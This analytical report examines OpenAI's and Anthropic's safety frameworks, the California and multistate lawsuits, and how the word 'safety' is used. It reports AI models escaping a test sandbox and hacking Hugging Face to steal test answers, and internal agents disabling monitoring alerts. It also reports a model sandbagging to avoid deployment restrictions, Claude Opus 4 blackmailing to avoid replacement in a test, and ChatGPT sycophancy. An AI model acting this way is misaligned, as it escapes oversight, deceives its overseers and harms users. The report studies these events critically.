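If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI comes close to admitting a breach in the system card. It had been monitoring internally used models for five months, but asynchronously, so actions could take effect without the monitor's approval. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report on internal deployment.

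### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading has some support. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the "associated risk" of severe harm. In the cybersecurity row, the description of the risk from a misaligned model includes the phrase about long-range autonomy. A model that can't act for long without direction doesn't pose that risk, so the safeguards may have nothing to minimise.

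But the rule doesn't mention autonomy. It does include the condition that the internal deployment be large-scale, so OpenAI could easily have added one about autonomy.

Appendix C.2, which the rule cites, is stronger evidence for the Midas Project. It lists claims OpenAI could use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is good enough. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. The appendix therefore treats a lack of autonomy as a way to satisfy the requirement. If a lack of autonomy meant the requirement didn't apply at all, as OpenAI's note says, the appendix would hardly need to list it.

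The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any area OpenAI tracks. If the cybersecurity rule also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that entry. OpenAI could reply that the entry is labelled only a "potential response".

The Midas Project's reading fits the words better, though OpenAI's is a reasonable account of their purpose. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, was less charitable to OpenAI, writing on X that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the Midas Project's case and reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion.

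The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. Under either one, OpenAI can do without strong internal safeguards if it has good evidence that the model lacks long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to present that evidence in a safeguards report and convince its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, that the evidence is sufficient. OpenAI needs no such report under its own reading once it has judged that the model lacks the ability.

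### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

OpenAI concedes that it has no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that agents complete through the command line. According to Nolan, the Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

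The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated networks suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage attack test run by Irregular, an outside security company. That test is arguably closer to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy than TerminalBench is, and the result is the best evidence for OpenAI's judgement.

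OpenAI's own definitions make the judgement harder to defend. A model has High capability if it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably hardened target, and a model that can do this already has most of what long-range autonomy requires. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate such attacks, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The judgement could still be consistent with the definitions, because a model can also qualify as High just by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

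OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as highly capable of hacking because it could not rule this out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because proxy tests had not demonstrated it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "out of an abundance of caution". Equal caution about autonomy would have required safeguards against misalignment under both readings. OpenAI could reply that it had never set a threshold for autonomy, but that is hardly a reason to be less cautious about it.

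None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was misaligned. Apollo Research, which tested it for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour, but also found that it was much better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it. The model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about biology or chemistry, and in some cases it reasoned that this would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment. Apollo warned that the model's greater ability may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to cause harm. Google DeepMind's safety case is an argument of this kind.

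The disagreement soon extended beyond one coding model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, the company took a similar approach to hacking risks in its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability.

### What SB 53 requires

The argument over wording may have legal consequences because of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. According to its official digest, the law requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, implement and publish a safety framework.

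Developers must also publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from a model. A system card containing them is enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from *internal* use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). The state keeps these summaries confidential, so outsiders can check less about unreleased models than about released ones.

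The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would be well above California's threshold but far below OpenAI's. Evidence that a model cannot cause severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, therefore does not rule out a catastrophic risk under the law.

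SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company has implemented and complied with its framework. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which Gallagher says applies per violation.

That exemption could protect OpenAI's statement that it was "activating the associated safeguards". A court might prefer the Midas Project's reading of the framework and still find that OpenAI had honestly and reasonably relied on its own reading. But the exemption covers misleading statements, not failure to follow a published framework. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher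 points out that no independent body can resolve a dispute like this before a model is released.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI names the new document as its framework under SB 53. In it, OpenAI describes levels of hacking ability and promises "appropriate" mitigations, but the document has no equivalent of the disputed rule about misalignment and covers internal use only "in some cases". Since then, a breach of the Preparedness Framework has not necessarily been a breach of the framework that SB 53 requires. The claim that OpenAI's safety framework is legally binding is therefore ambiguous unless the framework is named.

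### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, and a stronger model that it had not released had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026).

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His suit concerns danger to the public from models under development, unlike other lawsuits, which concern harm to ChatGPT users. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute on its title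 page. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", which means that it believes them but has yet to prove them.

| Statement | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI announced this itself |
| The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents | Alleged by the state; broadly consistent with other accounts |
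| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | The state attributes this account to OpenAI |
| OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped | Alleged |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to its office |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Alleged |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Alleged; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

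Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Other companies may have the same problem, since Anthropic's models also attacked real organisations during tests, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's public statements were misleading. Most of the measures he listed came after the attack, so they provide little evidence about the safeguards in place before it.

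### Safeguards that OpenAI removes for testing

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" when it trains and experiments with models. Some of this is ordinary practice, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it therefore tests dangerous abilities on versions of its models that almost never refuse for safety reasons. UK AISI likewise tested Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

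Once OpenAI removes the refusals, safety depends on the safeguards around the model, such as the sandbox, the monitoring and the people watching the test. The state alleges that these were also inadequate, that the test environment was "flawed and exploitable" and that OpenAI ran it without proper oversight. This is the more serious allegation, because a company can have good reasons to turn off refusals but hardly any to leave a sandbox insecure.

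The version of the model matters as much as the safeguards. The state says that the agents ran on "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models, so the GPT-5.6 Sol in the test probably differed from the one on sale. The statement "GPT-5.6 Sol has safeguards against hacking" could therefore be true of the product but not of the version in the test. Nor is the attack good evidence that the product would do the same when a customer uses it.

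Statements about sandboxes are just as easy to misread. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says that its coding product runs in a sandbox with network access off by default. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes the sentence "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" under the heading "Insider threats", in a list of measures to keep unreleased models secure ("egress" means outgoing network traffic). Neither statement describes a test in which hundreds of agents try to hack. A reader who combined them could easily conclude that OpenAI's experimental agents had no way to reach the internet.

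The state claims that OpenAI went further and directly assured the public that its testing environments could keep models from breaking out and doing damage. If the state can prove this, the assurance itself was wrong, and it misled even readers who understood it correctly. If the state's evidence consists of statements like those about the coding product and insider threats, the case may depend on how an ordinary reader would understand them.

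### What "over 80 times" counts

According to the complaint, OpenAI "has lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports this as agents having "escaped containment more than 80 times". But losing control of an agent may not mean that it escaped. An agent that disables a monitor without leaving its sandbox is arguably out of control but has not escaped, and an agent that OpenAI deliberately gave internet access could attack a stranger's server without escaping.

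"Loss of control" has several meanings in the relevant rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses it for risks that arise when people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident, which developers have to report, only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Developers also have to report incidents in which a model deceives them to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour. Many of the 80 incidents could therefore be losses of control in OpenAI's sense without being reportable under either of these SB 53 categories.

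The figure also lacks a denominator. Eighty incidents would be much more alarming in a thousand test runs than in ten million, although a single serious attack can matter more than the rate. The California Attorney General says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. If so, OpenAI is partly responsible for the lack of context.

### The July dispute over internal safeguards

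The attack revived the February argument. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". The models had reportedly acted independently for days, so they seem to meet the condition OpenAI had insisted on. The attack is only weak evidence about the older GPT-5.3-Codex. But for the newer models, both readings of the rule lead to the same result, so OpenAI could no longer rely on the difference between them.

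OpenAI might instead argue that a test is not a deployment. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, but only "appropriate security controls" while the model is in development. The rule about misalignment applies to "large-scale internal deployment", but the agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. On a strict reading, OpenAI may have had to apply those safeguards when staff used GPT-5.6 for their daily work, but not during the test that went wrong. That would be a serious gap in the framework, because OpenAI warns in the cybersecurity row that a capable model might get round sandboxes and monitoring.

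The framework does require safeguards during development at its highest level, Critical. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached this level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached it. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Breaking into one company does not show that a model can do this. Johnston thought the models qualified on a plain reading, but acknowledged that "of all severity levels" leaves room for dispute. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to that description, but whether it fits depends on how novel the methods were and how well the company had defended itself.

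OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

According to Boone, Bonta said that OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were deployed internally, OpenAI could not exclude them from the misalignment rule by calling their work a test.

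## ChatGPT: tests for catastrophic risk and the safety of vulnerable users

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 as the main model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, and published a system card for it that August. In its tests for catastrophic risk, OpenAI rated the risk from persuasion as medium and the risks from hacking, biological weapons and the ability to act autonomously as low. It also tested whether the model produced content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and the model avoided doing so in about 95% of text cases and 93% of spoken ones.

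None of these tests measured what happens when a lonely or distressed person talks to the model every day for months. OpenAI did discuss the subject in the card, under the heading of emotional reliance. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it, such as by saying, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study the effects over longer periods. It wrote that users might need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships.

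A careful reader of the card would have learned that OpenAI had noticed this risk but had not measured it. Someone who heard only that GPT-4o was "safety-tested" would not have known either fact.

### The April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it much more sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect mental health and encourage emotional over-reliance.

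The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model. Results on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. A model that answers direct questions about suicide well can still tell an angry person that everyone else is wrong.

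In the last check, called an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. One weakness of this test was that it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people enjoy flattery, a sycophantic model gets better ratings. As an invented example, suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others do well in such a test. Among 1,000 updates, 90 sycophantic and 540 ordinary ones would do well, so a good result would raise the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 90/630, or about 14%.

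Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. No release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good test results, and it relied on the results.

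The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention the release tests or the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed both three days later in a second account, where it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI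 had not announced this update because it expected the change to be minor.

GPT-4o and the way people used it had both changed since OpenAI wrote the 2024 system card. OpenAI had by then released five major updates to the model under the same name, and the card described none of them. OpenAI also conceded that giving "deeply personal advice" had not been a primary focus of its safety work, because people had used ChatGPT for this less often a year earlier.

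### Separate scores for separate harms

OpenAI has since published separate results for several of these problems. In its GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, it gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, where lower is better. It had no emotional reliance score to report yet. An addendum that October covered emotional reliance and mental health, and OpenAI published these figures alongside it:

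| Subject of the conversation | Acceptable answers, GPT-5 in August 2025 | Acceptable answers, GPT-5 in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the August model's 73% failure rate on them is not its failure rate among all users in a mental health crisis. But the rows show that one score is a poor guide to another. The August model did fairly well on self-harm and badly on psychosis, and an average would have hidden the difference.

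OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard tests with GPT-5.1, in November 2025. The next month, it reported that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.5% on mental health, up from its predecessor's 88.3%, and 93.8% on emotional reliance, down from 94.5%. The small drop may be noise, but the large improvement in mental health came with no visible improvement in emotional reliance, a closely related problem.

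These scores also depend on OpenAI's own definition of an acceptable answer, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, so a good score on short exchanges is weak evidence that ChatGPT is safe for someone who talks to it for weeks.

Even rare failures can affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Multiplying this number by the 9% failure rate on self-harm would not give the number of people who got bad answers, because the test conversations were harder than typical ones.

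### The lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was dangerous. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed its own case under its consumer protection laws, and together they accuse OpenAI of misleading parents, according to *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026). None of these claims has been proved.

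The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Some of this is misuse, which OpenAI did test for. The alleged harm to Allan Brooks was different, because he had not asked for anything forbidden that the model could have refused. Florida alleges that ChatGPT spent weeks persuading Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it told him it wasn't. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

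### What OpenAI's statements covered

The states object to very different kinds of statements. Some of those below come from Florida's complaint, and others from Kampmark's summary of the eight states' suits in *Defective Products* (2026).

| Statement | What the words cover | What the states say it led people to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | The company's aims | ChatGPT is safe to use |
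| "Safe by default", about teenagers | Protections that apply unless someone changes the settings | ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers and protects them adequately |
| A "13+" rating in the App Store | The age group for which the store rates the app | ChatGPT is appropriate for teenagers |
| There are "limits" on "risky or unsafe requests" | Some requests that ChatGPT won't fulfil | Those limits protect users from dangerous answers |
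| "Team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", Altman's description of GPT-5 | Knowledge and ability | ChatGPT can do complex work without human oversight |

Only the statements about teenagers and unsafe requests are about protecting users. Altman's remark about experts is about ability, but it could still mislead someone about safety, because a person who believes it may trust ChatGPT's advice on mixing medicines. Florida cites a teenager who died after allegedly receiving such advice.

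Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The tests in the GPT-4o system card were not adequate for assessing the risks of long conversations with a depressed sixteen-year-old, though they may have been adequate for assessing the risks of biological weapons.

The attorneys general tend to put this more bluntly than OpenAI did. Iowa's Brenna Bird said that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arkansas's Tim Griffin said that OpenAI "represented to Arkansans that ChatGPT was safe" (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). Both are summaries by the people suing, and a court will have to look at the actual advertisements.

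### Gaps in Florida's evidence

Florida sometimes treats evidence about one thing as evidence about another, much as it says consumers were led to do. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and compressed months of testing into one week. But the team that did this testing evaluates catastrophic risks. With six months, the team would presumably have learned more about weapons and hacking, but it might have learned nothing about sycophancy. The allegation that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to study harm to users is more relevant.

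Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became "overly supportive but disingenuous", and connects it with harm to several people, including Brooks and Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide. The admission was about one update, which was in use for less than a week. Florida notes that Raine died on the day Altman gave a talk, and that talk was online by 15 April, before the update went out. According to The New York Times, Brooks's conversations took place in May, after the rollback.

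The admission therefore doesn't explain either case. That may not help OpenAI much, because if ChatGPT behaved this way both before and after the bad update, restoring the previous version did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's score in the GPT-5 system card also suggests that some sycophancy remained.

Several of the studies Florida cites concern chatbots in general. One found that 90% of the time, chatbots including ChatGPT supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month, but this figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT did so. Another found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, but this could be because lonely people use it more. Research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate provides more direct evidence about ChatGPT, because its researchers posed as teenagers and talked to ChatGPT itself. They reported that it typically gave a brief warning and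 then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

### OpenAI's defence

In its public reply, OpenAI focuses on its current protections. It says it has built "industry-leading" protections for users of different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards around subjects such as suicide.

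Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the incidents in the eight states' suits may date from before then. If so, they are poor evidence about the teen version. The new protections also do little to show that OpenAI's earlier statements were true. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the teen protections don't work as intended.

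OpenAI has made more specific legal arguments in private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses accurate facts, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. These arguments could help against claims of negligence or defective design. They help much less against a claim of deception, since a company can mislead people about a service as easily as about a product.

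In September, Florida asked the court in its existing case for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI has been trying to keep the case away from a state jury, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (Tom's Hardware). Arkansas wants a court to halt OpenAI's tests of its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. Arkansas made that request mainly in response to the attack on Hugging Face, and granting it would not make ChatGPT safer for a distressed teenager.

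### What a reasonable consumer would understand

Under Florida law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead "the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. Even a literally true statement can be deceptive. The state also doesn't have to show that Adam Raine's parents had read any particular advertisement. This matters because some of the statements, such as Altman's August 2025 remark about Ph.D. experts, were made after Raine had died that April.

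Florida's case looks weakest on the statement that safety is core to OpenAI's mission. Courts generally allow companies some vague self-praise because they assume sensible people don't rely on it. A hospital can say that patients come first without promising that every operation will succeed. The halo effect may well lead people to trust a product because the company has good intentions, but a judge could decide that a reasonable person would not make that inference.

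The messages to parents are different. One LinkedIn post that Florida cites has the words "chatgpt helps keep teens safe by default" in its web address. A parent reading this would think of self-harm, sex, drugs and strangers long before nerve agents. The Federal Trade Commission, whose interpretations Florida courts must take into account, judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Here that group is parents, who have little reason to know that AI companies often use "safety" to mean something else.

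Saying that it doesn't test for the harms in the lawsuits would be a poor excuse for OpenAI, because the ordinary meaning of this message covers those harms. OpenAI could better argue that "helps keep" means only some protection, and that the protections exist. Whether that is enough probably depends on how well the protections worked when OpenAI made the statement, which outsiders can't tell from its published scores.

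OpenAI could also point to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, though Florida complains that the advertisements don't mention this. But people usually understand "mistakes" to mean wrong facts, so the notice doesn't prepare them for a chatbot that agrees with them for three weeks while they lose touch with reality. The 2024 system card's discussion of emotional reliance was a more relevant warning, but very few parents read system cards.

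Nobody seems to have asked parents how they understood OpenAI's statements. Florida cites more than a dozen studies of how chatbots behave and affect people, but none of how consumers interpreted those statements. Parties in false advertising cases often commission surveys to test this. Researchers could show one group of parents the actual post and another a plain description of ChatGPT, then ask both groups which harms they believed OpenAI had protected teenagers against. If the two groups gave similar answers, the post would not be what misled them.

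## Anthropic: from a safety level to a share prospectus

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it called "AI Safety Level 3", a set of measures against people who want to build weapons or steal the model. Seventeen months later it filed a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. On the cover, it mentioned its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility", which describes what the company cares about. A customer can't learn from either phrase whether Claude gives sound medical advice.

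### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's safety levels were modeled on those in biology, where laboratories handle more dangerous germs at higher biosafety levels. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) had deployment measures, which limit what customers can get a model to do, and security measures, which protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's protections.

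Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that the next level added classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about these weapons. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks that extract long chains of useful instructions. Anthropic states that the measures do not aim to address anything unrelated to these weapons, stop jailbreaks that are not universal, or hide single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin.

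The security half has more than 100 controls, mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a government. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and a thief could send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying them would take 23 days.

The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), gives the same two aims, preventing catastrophic misuse and protecting the model's weights, and neither covers misalignment. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 described a test in which the model, placed in a fictional scenario, often resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. That result did not contradict the claim that Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections, because those protections were not designed to stop the model from blackmailing people.

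Both aims also have exceptions. Anthropic states in its plan for these safeguards that some users can access models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised the policy so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, but kept the name "ASL-3". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused the company of weakening the standard just before it had to meet it.

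Anthropic activated the level as a precaution, without having determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, so the activation was not a finding that the model was dangerous. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI later applied protections to GPT-5.3-Codex on the same precautionary basis.

### Whether the name sounds like a rating

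A higher AI Safety Level means that a model may be more dangerous and that Anthropic has protected it more heavily. The levels work like biosafety levels, which rise with the danger of the germ. But "AI Safety Level 3" sounds like a score, so a reader could take it to mean that a model at level 3 is safer than one at level 2, just as a car with five stars in a crash-test rating is safer than a car with four.

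These two effects can cancel out. Suppose an older model would give real help to 2% of the people who ask it about building a weapon, and a newer one without protections would help 20%. If the new protections stop nine out of ten of those people, the newer model also helps 2%. It has a higher safety level but is no safer than the older model, even against the one kind of misuse the level is about.

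Headlines can leave out what a safety standard covers. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, accurately describes the measures as a way to reduce abuse such as weapons development, but the headline doesn't mention that the rules concern weapons and theft. According to the line below it, the protections are meant "to prevent anyone from stealing the entire model weights". Anthropic designed them mainly against attackers outside governments, so "anyone" wrongly includes foreign intelligence services, which are probably the most capable thieves. One headline is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many readers took ASL-3 for a general safety rating.

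Anthropic has since made the levels much less prominent. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, discusses them in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". The main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports, with rules for what the reports contain and for outside review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, has the same structure.

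Naming the risk being rated is probably an improvement for readers. People could dispute Anthropic's "low" rating for the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2, but they could see which risk it was about.

The name "Responsible Scaling Policy" has become harder to interpret. According to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, the February version dropped Anthropic's commitments to pause development unilaterally. Someone who formed an opinion of the policy in 2023 may still credit the company with a promise it has withdrawn.

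### "Safety" in the prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes "safety" in the company's mission. Anthropic explains that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to consist of financially disinterested experts in AI safety and other fields, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote.

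All this concerns who runs the company. It could make Claude safer, but that is a bridging argument, and it needs evidence that the trustees would and could block a dangerous release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is doubtful. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone Claude had harmed could not rely on it.

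"Safety" can also mean a research programme. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's models increasingly perform the company's research, "including our safety research". A misaligned Claude could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic is giving a reason why its safety research might fail, although a large safety research programme is usually a reason for confidence.

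In the filing, Anthropic makes more modest claims about its product's safety than its reputation suggests. It says it has deployed safeguards to detect and block misuse and misbehaviour, but calls them "incomplete" and says people have got round them before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Customers who choose Claude because they think it is safe are relying on product safety more than on any other meaning of the word.

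Anthropic also treats its safety stance as a political risk to its business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company expects the stance might bring heavier scrutiny or disproportionate regulation. The clearest example is its dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan recounts that Anthropic refused to allow every lawful government use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to national security. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

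The refusal cost Anthropic business, so it is better evidence of the company's priorities than any sentence in a prospectus. A careless developer would have been less likely to refuse. However, the refusal is still only indirect evidence about Claude.

### What the risk factors correct

Anthropic opens the prospectus by saying that AI, "if managed well", could speed up science, greatly increase economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. It then spends more than 90 pages on what could go wrong. It warns that its most capable models have shown abilities that could provide "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. According to Nolan, it also says that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

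That last warning is more useful than a general statement that AI is risky, because it gives investors reason to be less confident in any alignment score that Anthropic publishes. It also fits the evidence that recent Claude models often suspect they are being tested.

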